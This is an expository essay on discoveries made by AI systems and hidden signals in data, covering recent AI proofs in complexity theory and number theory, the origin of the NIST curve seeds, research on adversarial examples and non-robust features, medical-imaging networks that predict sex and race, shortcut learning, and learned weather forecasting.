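The formula for the triples problem is an instance of 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The input is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the n variables satisfies them all. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers have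 used this hypothesis to derive how hard many other problems are.

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow describes the result on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For n variables and m conditions, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

where O hides constant factors. The exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c, though very slowly, because squaring n makes √log n only about 1.4 times larger. The algorithm also gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

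People soon found easier ways to see why the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared on 27 October, labelled "Human understanding: some parts". By the next day, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest algorithm. In his blog post, Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the argument. Three weeks later, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026), a blog post by a writer with a doctorate in physics, outlined the disproof for general readers. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) then reported an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore ideas, but wrote that the main ideas behind their constructions were their own.

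The algorithm had therefore been within human reach for 27 years. Researchers may have missed it partly because so many of them believed the hypothesis and built on it. Their failure to notice it is not evidence that it was too complex for them.

Human proofs also tend to start out messy. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on an early manuscript of a difficult result, the switching lemma, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser then asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

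Mathematicians have understood some AI results faster than others. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that mathematicians were learning little from OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A month later, experts had made sense of an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

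### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. A smooth function, Li(x), approximates it well, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for some constant C and all large x

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · √x · log x

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, though in a different form. Mathematicians could notice the pattern, state it in one line, test it on a computer and work out its consequences without knowing why it held.

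On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and came without a readable paper. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, that the actual length was 60,000 pages, and that he expected most of the material to be unnecessary.

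Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that it proved the right statement, and ran several independent checking programs on it. Two of these programs have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

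A few hours before the communities certified the proof, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand it or confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The checks resolved the objection about correctness but not the one about understanding. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

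A readable proof is not always a better one. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had written for human readers. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

The length of Alpöge's proof overstated its complexity. According to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *Claude再推進黎曼猜想研究 1700萬行證明程式碼大幅縮減至7.6萬行* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and a computer verified the shorter version too. The shorter proof appeared within a week of the first.

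Mathematicians have begun to write an explanation of the proof, which shorter code alone does not provide. Rubinstein produced a 265-page draft guide with the help of several AI models. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one central inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements that it does not prove. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that also omits the proof of a crucial bound. People can follow the overall argument in both accounts, but the hardest part still depends on the Lean code. Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge on 1 December (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

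The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an argument is a proof only if people can share it and gain understanding from it. By that definition, Alpöge's code was not a proof in November but might become one later without any change in its logic. The theorem is true either way. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives a more practical reason to want an explanation. He writes that if human mathematicians understood the new ideas in the hundreds of AI papers OpenAI had released in October, they could use those ideas to do all sorts of new things. Torres reports that Aaronson expects it to take years to distill the Riemann proof's ideas.

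The local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, had a similar start. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents an AI proof from 18 October that the company formalized in Lean the next day. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. The quick computer check doesn't show how soon people will understand the argument. What happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a weak guide, because proofs in different fields can differ greatly in how much they simplify.

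### Numbers that only looked random

Unlike theorems, ciphers are designed to leave no usable pattern. In 2000, a US standard adopted a set of elliptic curves, which computers use to produce digital signatures. The US National Security Agency had supplied the numbers behind the curves. Each curve's equation has a coefficient b that comes from scrambling a 160-bit "seed". The agency never explained how it chose the seeds, and some people suspected that it had tried many until it found a curve with a secret weakness.

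The best available story, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, was that an employee of the agency had made the seeds from a humorous phrase such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateur investigators searched for the phrase without success. An internal Claude model found the true origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock. It computes each new number from the last:

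Xₖ₊₁ = (25,214,903,917 · Xₖ + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

Once someone suspects this generator, an ordinary computer can try every starting time in 1997 and 1998. The clock counts seconds, so there are about 63 million possibilities, or roughly 26 bits. A false match with even one 160-bit seed is extremely unlikely. Valsorda (2026), who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, confirmed it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by reimplementing the algorithm from scratch.

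The recipe produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the agency published, and Valsorda could not find the rule that excluded the others. But any programmer can grasp the main pattern in a minute. Investigators had missed it because they trusted a false recollection and searched phrases instead of clock times.

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. *The Record* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current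 use.

Cryptographers have strong reasons to look for such weaknesses, so these were evidently hard for people to find. Outsiders cannot judge whether the underlying structure is simple, like the origin of the seeds, or too complex for a person to follow, because the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

### Hard to find, hard to check, hard to understand

These three kinds of difficulty often occur separately. The seeds were hard to find, but easy to check and understand. A 549-move win is easy to check with a computer and to use with a table, but no one can explain it. The Riemann proof was hard to find and, at 17 million lines, too long for a person to check by reading, but computers checked it in a day and work on simplifying it began almost at once.

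When a machine finds something before people do, that is evidence only that it was hard to find. No case here has yet remained unexplained after a long, serious attempt to explain it. The chess endings have been unexplained for decades, but little effort has gone into explaining them. People have worked hard to explain the Riemann proof, but only for about two weeks.

Mathematics may also be an unpromising place to look for Smith's long patterns. Researchers give AI systems problems that people can state, and a program can check a proof only against an exact statement. The successes therefore concern theorems whose statements fit on a page, however long their proofs. A pattern that nobody can state could not be among these problems. The natural place to look for one is in data that people collected without knowing what was in them.

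## Images, where networks use signals that people do not see

People take photographs and medical scans to record a dog, a lung or a knee, but the pixels also record many details that nobody was looking for, and networks can use some of them. The clearest demonstration uses small photographs of animals and vehicles, because researchers could make every clue that people rely on useless and see what a network learned from the rest.

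### Training on labels that look wrong

The experiment grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network mislabels them, for instance labeling a dog as a frog. Someone with access to the network's parameters can usually make such a picture. Many researchers regarded these failures as bugs caused by overfitting or by the large number of pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the alterations often change patterns that really do help to tell dogs from frogs.

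They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for furriness, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the right answer:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is also *robust* if the correlation holds up when an adversary makes the most damaging change δ from a permitted set of small changes:

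E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A *non-robust* feature is useful, but an adversary can reverse its correlation with the answer by changing each pixel slightly. A dog's ears are a robust feature, because such small changes cannot make them look like a frog's. A faint texture might be non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, because both lower the loss.

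Ilyas and colleagues tested whether useful non-robust features exist by building training sets in which little else could help a network learn. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs with the correct labels.
2. For each training photograph they picked a new class t, almost always a wrong one.
3. They altered the photograph until the network classified it as t. The computer searched for the picture x′ with the lowest loss L(x′, t) within a small distance of the original. Spread evenly, the permitted change comes to less than 1% of the range of each colour value.
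4. They labelled the altered photograph t.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs that nobody had altered.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the labels scrambled. The researchers repeated the procedure on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad classes.

| Training set | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Correct on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
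|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the fixed rule gives every altered dog the label "frog" and every altered frog the label "horse". A person who learned from these pictures would call an ordinary frog a horse and get every test photograph wrong. The network got 43.7% of them right, so it had learned a good deal from the faint alterations.

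### Whether the hidden features are real

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations might add traces of ordinary, robust features to the images. He tested this by training a simple linear classifier that could use only robust features. It classified 23.5% of ordinary photographs correctly after training on the randomly labelled set, so robust features explain part of the score in that row. It classified only 6.8% correctly, worse than guessing, after training on the set with the fixed rule. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the last row.

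Another commenter suggested that the second network was merely copying the first. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that networks of quite different designs also learned from the altered pictures. Copying the first network would also help with ordinary photographs only if what the first network had learned worked on them.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. He searched for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others trained in the same way. These fooled a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for alterations made by the usual method. When he trained a network on the altered pictures with their shifted labels, it classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave 75.9% of them the shifted labels, much as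 a person taught from the same pictures would. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this result and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments. Their networks scored 62.0% when the training pictures were labelled at random and 33.4% when they were labelled by the fixed rule, but only 11.3% and 7.8% when the alterations were of Nakkiran's kind. They also measured how common each kind of alteration is by checking whether one aimed at one network changed the output of four others that differed only in their random starting values. When each colour value could change by at most 1 step out of 255, about 64% of the successful alterations barely affected the other four networks, so they exploited quirks of a single network. When the limit was 8 steps,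 the figure was only 0.2%. The original finding has therefore held up for seven years, although the smallest alterations mostly exploit such quirks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a more fundamental objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that a truly useful feature should help under many ways of learning, not only when a network learns from labels. They tried three methods that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. For each method, they divided the accuracy reached with non-robust features by the accuracy reached with the original photographs. The lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.307, against 0.791 for robust features, and on a second collection it was 0.134, against 0.672. They concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of learning than truly useful features.

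The features may still be real. A method that never sees a label tends to learn whatever stands out most in a picture, and in these pictures that is the wrong animal. It could easily miss a faint but real signal, just as linear predictors miss the rule in the hidden-parity example.

Non-robust features may also be more familiar than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network detects a fragment of a familiar pattern, in a form that people wouldn't pick out by itself.

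In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) distinguished real features that only "alien" perception can detect from artefacts of deep learning. He compared the artefacts to lens flares, the bright spots that appear when light bounces around inside a camera. A flare is not an object in the scene, and scientists usually try to get rid of such things, but it shows that a strong light was shining towards the lens. A feature can therefore predict well on held-out photographs and still be an artefact. Buckner called for a theory that would distinguish such artefacts from real features.

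The photographs in these tests also came from the same collections as the training pictures, so the tests cannot distinguish patterns in the animals from patterns left by the way people chose, shrank or compressed the pictures. The experiment shows that networks use predictive signals that people do not see. It does not measure how complicated those signals are, and people can name the animals perfectly well without them.

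### Sex and age in the eye and the heartbeat

Networks have done things with medical images that specialists could not. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. Doctors examine such photographs for signs of disease, but they had no way to tell a man's retina from a woman's.

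The network could tell the sexes apart with an AUC of 0.97, according to the summary in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's estimates of age were off by 3.26 years on average. That is good, but guessing the same middling age for every test patient would give an average error of only about seven years, because many of them came from a British study that had recruited only people aged 40 to 69.

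Other predictions were weaker, with an AUC of 0.71 for smoking and 0.70 for heart trouble. Some of this accuracy may come from age and sex alone, because a network that can identify a patient as an elderly man can use that to estimate his risk of heart trouble. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) studied retinal images from 3,000 Qatari citizens and found that age and sex do affect such predictions (*Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*).

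Later studies also found that networks can predict age and sex from images of the retina, but their accuracy varied. A review, *Deep Learning Algorithms for Screening and Diagnosis of Systemic Diseases*, gives AUCs for sex from 0.85 to 0.97 and average errors for age from 2.4 to 6.3 years. A few of the studies it covers suggest that the signal comes from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the macula, the area of sharpest vision. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a mixed population of clinic patients and got an AUC of only 0.80 for sex. It rose to 0.90 with three-dimensional scans, which also cut the average error for age from 6.3 years to 4.5. So some of the error that looked irreducible arose because flat photographs lack information that the scans capture.

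Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, did not reveal what the first network was using to determine sex. But the paper that summarises Poplin's results also uses a "fundus sex index", which its researchers calculate from measurable properties of colour photographs. To the extent that such an index predicts sex, that part of the signal can be described briefly, and people had missed it. Researchers have also tried to train people to see the difference.

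Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, show a similar pattern. In 2019 Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a network on ten-second ECGs from 499,727 patients and tested it on 275,056 others. It identified sex correctly in 90.4% of the test patients, with an AUC of 0.97, and its age estimates were off by 6.9 years on average. Patients whose estimated age exceeded their real age by more than seven years often had high blood pressure, coronary disease or a weakly pumping heart, which suggests that the network was responding to the state of the heart and not to the recording equipment. The same group trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an intermittent irregular heartbeat, from ECGs recorded while the rhythm was normal, and reached an AUC of 0.87.

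Cardiologists already knew that men's and women's ECGs differ on average, for instance in how long the heart takes to reset after each beat. The network may have combined many such small differences, some of them known, more effectively than a doctor could by eye.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They treat race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one, and report that radiologists widely assume the task to be almost impossible for people. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

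*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the three main collections of chest X-rays held 371,858 images from 65,079 patients, 223,640 from 64,740, and 227,882 from 113,818. A study of 1,296 chest X-rays by other researchers had found an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that its training procedure caused the low score, but they had no access to the data.

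The obvious explanations did not account for the networks' accuracy. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks also did just as well on X-rays in which doctors had found nothing wrong.

The researchers then damaged the images to find out where the signal was. For most tests they trained new networks on the damaged images, but for noise and blur they tested networks trained on clean ones. The figures below come from one of the three collections. The figures for ninths of an image measure how well a network separates white patients from all others, and most of the rest concern Black patients.

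| Change to the chest X-rays | Trained on changed images? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.97 |
| Brightest areas, mostly bone, dimmed | yes | 0.96 |
| Shrunk to 160 × 160 pixels | yes | above 0.95 |
| Any one ninth of the image blacked out | yes | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | yes | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Random noise added | no | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | no | 0.64 to 0.72 |

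Noise and blur reduced performance the most, though partly, no doubt, because the networks had never met noisy or blurred images. When the researchers instead trained networks on images with the fine detail filtered out, performance stayed high until the pictures were badly degraded. With the opposite filter, which removes broad shapes and keeps only fine detail, the networks still predicted race well from pictures that the radiologists on the team could not even recognise as X-rays. One of the *Distill* comments had also shown that networks can classify ordinary photographs from fine detail alone.

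The signal is therefore spread over most of the image, at coarse and fine scales, and much of it is repeated. We would expect this if many faint differences each contributed a little, as in the example of the million pushes. But a pattern with a short description, such as a slight shift in overall contrast, can also be present everywhere. There is some evidence for this. In another study, a model that was given only the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their positions, reached an AUC of about 0.77. That is well below what the full networks achieved, so either the rest of the signal is more complicated or nobody has found the right short description yet.

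Networks also learn this information without being trained to. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, kept its internal features fixed, and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. This unintended learning worried the researchers more than the prediction itself, because a diagnostic network could make worse decisions for one group and a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way to notice.

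### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed that a surprising prediction may mean little. Using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a large American study of arthritis, they trained networks to predict which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. ZME Science reports that the networks were right 73% of the time about beer and 63% of the time about beans. These accuracies are hard to compare with an AUC, because how good they are depends on how many patients abstained.

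The researchers' institution, Dartmouth Health, says that the predictions have no medical basis and calls them a case of shortcut learning. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that a network could also learn the year in which an X-ray was taken. The year, the clinic and the machine all leave traces in an image. If one clinic serves a region where people eat more beans, a network that recognises the clinic can use it to predict whether a patient eats beans.

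Men's knees are larger than women's on average, and men drink more beer, so an anatomist who knew nothing about the clinics could also beat chance at predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, which cites the bean result, therefore overstates its case when it says such tasks should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. The beer signal may be partly a shortcut and partly a fact about bodies. It is a real regularity in those X-rays, but it doesn't show what beer does to knees, and nobody should expect it to hold in a country with different habits.

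Other shortcuts are more dangerous because the predictions look medically sensible. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, lists networks that recognised a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors had already inserted to treat it. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, also from 2026, notes that networks for detecting pneumonia varied substantially in accuracy between hospital systems, and that networks for detecting COVID-19 could exploit differences between collections of X-rays instead of signs of the disease. Testing the networks on a random split of the same data would not have exposed any of these failures.

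### Telling a shortcut from a bodily signal

A network that has learned to recognise one hospital's equipment should do badly on images from elsewhere, but the networks that predicted race still did well. Those trained on any one of the three collections of chest X-rays had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.98 for Black patients in the other two, and as low as 0.89 for Asian patients.

Researchers can also hold the equipment constant. Gichoya and colleagues found that the networks still predicted race when all the images came from a single machine or a single hospital site. Performance fell, but stayed above chance, when the networks were given photographs of X-rays instead of the original digital files. In *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age*, Balal, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks could predict age and sex from scans of the front of the eye. All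 557,468 scans, from 20,542 patients in London, came from one model of scanner, so a network could not succeed by recognising which scanner model was used.

Matching patients is often the most revealing way to check what a network has learned. In 2019 Marcus Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect hip fractures in X-rays, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. When they tested it on patients with and without fractures who were matched for age, sex and similar traits, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the groups for factors such as the scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The network had mostly learned which patients were likely to have a fracture and how hospitals handle them.

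A newer approach is to edit the image. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper, describes a model that produces altered versions of a chest X-ray. If adding a sign of one disease changes a network's prediction for another, the network is probably using a shortcut. This only works for features that somebody has thought of editing, so it helps less with signals that nobody can describe.

The race signal passed the hospital test, but it could still depend on a shortcut. All three collections came from American hospitals, so a shortcut that they share would work in each of them. For instance, Black patients across the country might more often have their X-rays taken in emergency departments, with portable machines and different settings. A network that detected those settings would then predict race well in every hospital.

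Later work suggests that something like this accounts for part of the signal. In a 2024 paper on which *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) builds, William Lotter found that the way hospitals acquire chest X-rays influences how networks recognise race. Correcting for this also reduced a known bias in diagnostic networks, which tend to miss disease in some groups of patients. Another 2024 paper reported that randomly varying the training images makes networks worse at detecting race, as expected if they had relied partly on superficial properties of the images. Neither result accounts for the whole signal, and the experiments on single machines suggest that some of it comes from patients' bodies.

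The result for sex is easier to interpret. Men and women mostly go to the same clinics and are photographed with the same cameras, so it is hard to think of a difference in equipment that would reveal a patient's sex, and studies in several countries have repeated the finding. A cleaner test for race would assign patients to machines and settings at random. Traces of the equipment could then not predict a patient's race, so any remaining signal would have to come from the patient.

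## Weather, earthquakes, proteins and materials

Physicists have known the basic laws governing air, rock and molecules for about a century or longer, whereas nobody knows what links a chest X-ray to a patient's race. A network that predicts a storm or a protein's shape is therefore unlikely to have found a new force. It may have found a regularity that follows from the known laws but nobody had worked out, a faster way to calculate what people could already calculate, or a short pattern that a simpler model would also find.

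### How learned weather models work

A conventional forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A computer then solves the equations for moving air, heat and moisture on a grid, at most a few minutes at a time. A learned model replaces the equations with a network:

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t); θ)

Here x(t) lists the temperature, wind and other quantities at every grid point, θ stands for the network's parameters, and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. For a ten-day forecast, the computer feeds each output back in as the next input. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, whose small version has 36.7 million parameters, takes two states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second.

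Developers train these networks on about 40 years of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. The networks therefore learn from data that the known equations have already shaped. Most of them also start their forecasts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state that a physics-based system has produced.

Forecasters usually run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly, to see how uncertain the outlook is. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system, the IFS. According to ECMWF, the ensemble version of AIFS has 229 million parameters and a grid spacing of about 30 kilometres, and it produces different forecasts by adding random noise inside the network.

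### How they compare with physics-based forecasts

Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's medium-range errors in 2025 were typically 5–15% smaller than the IFS's. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, which gives half a day to a day of extra warning. It located tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimated their strength.

The physics-based IFS is still more accurate in some comparisons. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared wind forecasts from the IFS and AIFS ensembles with measurements from 9,246 stations between July and November 2025. The IFS was substantially better at every forecast range. After a standard statistical correction to both, the gap shrank and was significant mostly at short range. The IFS's grid spacing of about 9 kilometres may help, because the wind at a station depends on nearby hills.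 However, AIFS runs ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

Low average error can also be misleading. If a forecast puts a small storm in the wrong place, the usual error measure penalises it twice, once for the false prediction and once for missing the real storm. Training on that measure therefore favours forecasts that leave small storms out. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 2024 from weather services around the world and found that all the learned models had too little energy in features smaller than about 2,000 kilometres. The model with the lowest errors after day seven also produced the smoothest forecasts.

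Record-breaking weather is a harder test of whether a network has learned something general. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models predicted record heat, cold and wind better than learned ones. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that the comparison was unfair. Networks trained to minimise squared error predict roughly the average of the possible outcomes, which is seldom a record. A single run of a physics-based model shows one possible outcome, which may be extreme.

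Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, using heat over land in 2022. Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the IFS at predicting, three days ahead, whether a record would be broken. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A statistical correction brought the IFS figure down to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. *Beyond the record* (2026) also found that learned ensembles did better for most variables and lead times, even beyond local records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a fairer score for single forecasts and found that GraphCast and another network, FuXi, were the most informative in most settings.

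These results are good evidence that the networks do more than reproduce a location's past weather. They are weaker evidence that the networks can handle conditions unlike anything in their training data. A temperature that sets a July record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so the networks may have been trained on similar conditions from elsewhere.

The first version of the AIFS also depended on the analysis it was trained on, and had evidently learned some patterns that came from that analysis and not from the atmosphere. In 2026 an upgrade to the IFS changed the analysis from which both systems start. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in the old AIFS's near-surface temperatures rose by up to 20% in tests with the new analysis. Further training on the new analysis restored most of the lost accuracy, and ECMWF introduced the retrained version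 together with the upgrade on 12 May.

### What the networks have learned about the air

An old estimate put the records needed to forecast the weather from past data alone at about 10³⁰ years. It assumed that forecasters would look for a past state resembling today's and predict that the same weather would follow. Neural networks can forecast from 40 years of records, partly because they can learn from similar events in different places.

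*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a further explanation. The training data leave out small, fast motions, such as gusts and individual clouds, where errors grow fastest. The networks learn how these motions affect large weather systems on average, without following each one. Physics-based models use hand-written formulas for this average effect, which are their leading source of uncertainty.

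The researchers tested the idea on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks given all the variables at every step. The four published versions of Huawei's Pangu-Weather model showed a similar pattern. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps.

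Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict past weather from present conditions. It was skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forward network. Friction and mixing erase information in the real atmosphere, and a physics-based simulation run backwards quickly becomes unstable. The networks have therefore learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

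The average effect of small motions on large ones is the best candidate in weather for a high-complexity regularity. It follows from known physics, but people have tried for decades to write it down, and networks seem to capture it better than those attempts. Other things the networks have learned are familiar. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, found internal features of GraphCast that correspond to tropical cyclones, sea ice and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. When they altered the cyclone feature, the predicted hurricanes changed in physically sensible ways. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) reports that the small disturbances that grow fastest in FuXi also grow strongly in a physics-based model.

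### Chaos and the limit of prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast starts with a temperature error of 0.01 degrees, and the error doubles every day. It reaches 0.32 degrees after five days and 10.24 degrees after ten. If forecasts become useless once they are 5 degrees off, this one lasts about nine days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. In general, the forecast lasts

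T = (doubling time) × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

Pinball is much harder to predict. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. Twelve bounces multiply it by about 240 million, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk.

This limit applies to people, physics-based programs and networks, since none of them can recover information that the measurements do not contain. Better methods can still reduce other errors, and chaos does not rule out predicting averages or slow changes. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a network to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather between two weeks and two months ahead. The network matched ECMWF's physics-based ensemble overall and beat it on several measures in weeks five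 and six.

The atmosphere may have a stricter limit than the formula suggests. Errors in very small motions double much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to larger scales. Each improvement in the measurements would therefore extend the forecast by less than the previous one. If the first improvement added four days, the next two, the next one, and so on, even perfect instruments would never add more than eight days in total. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it is the main reason they usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

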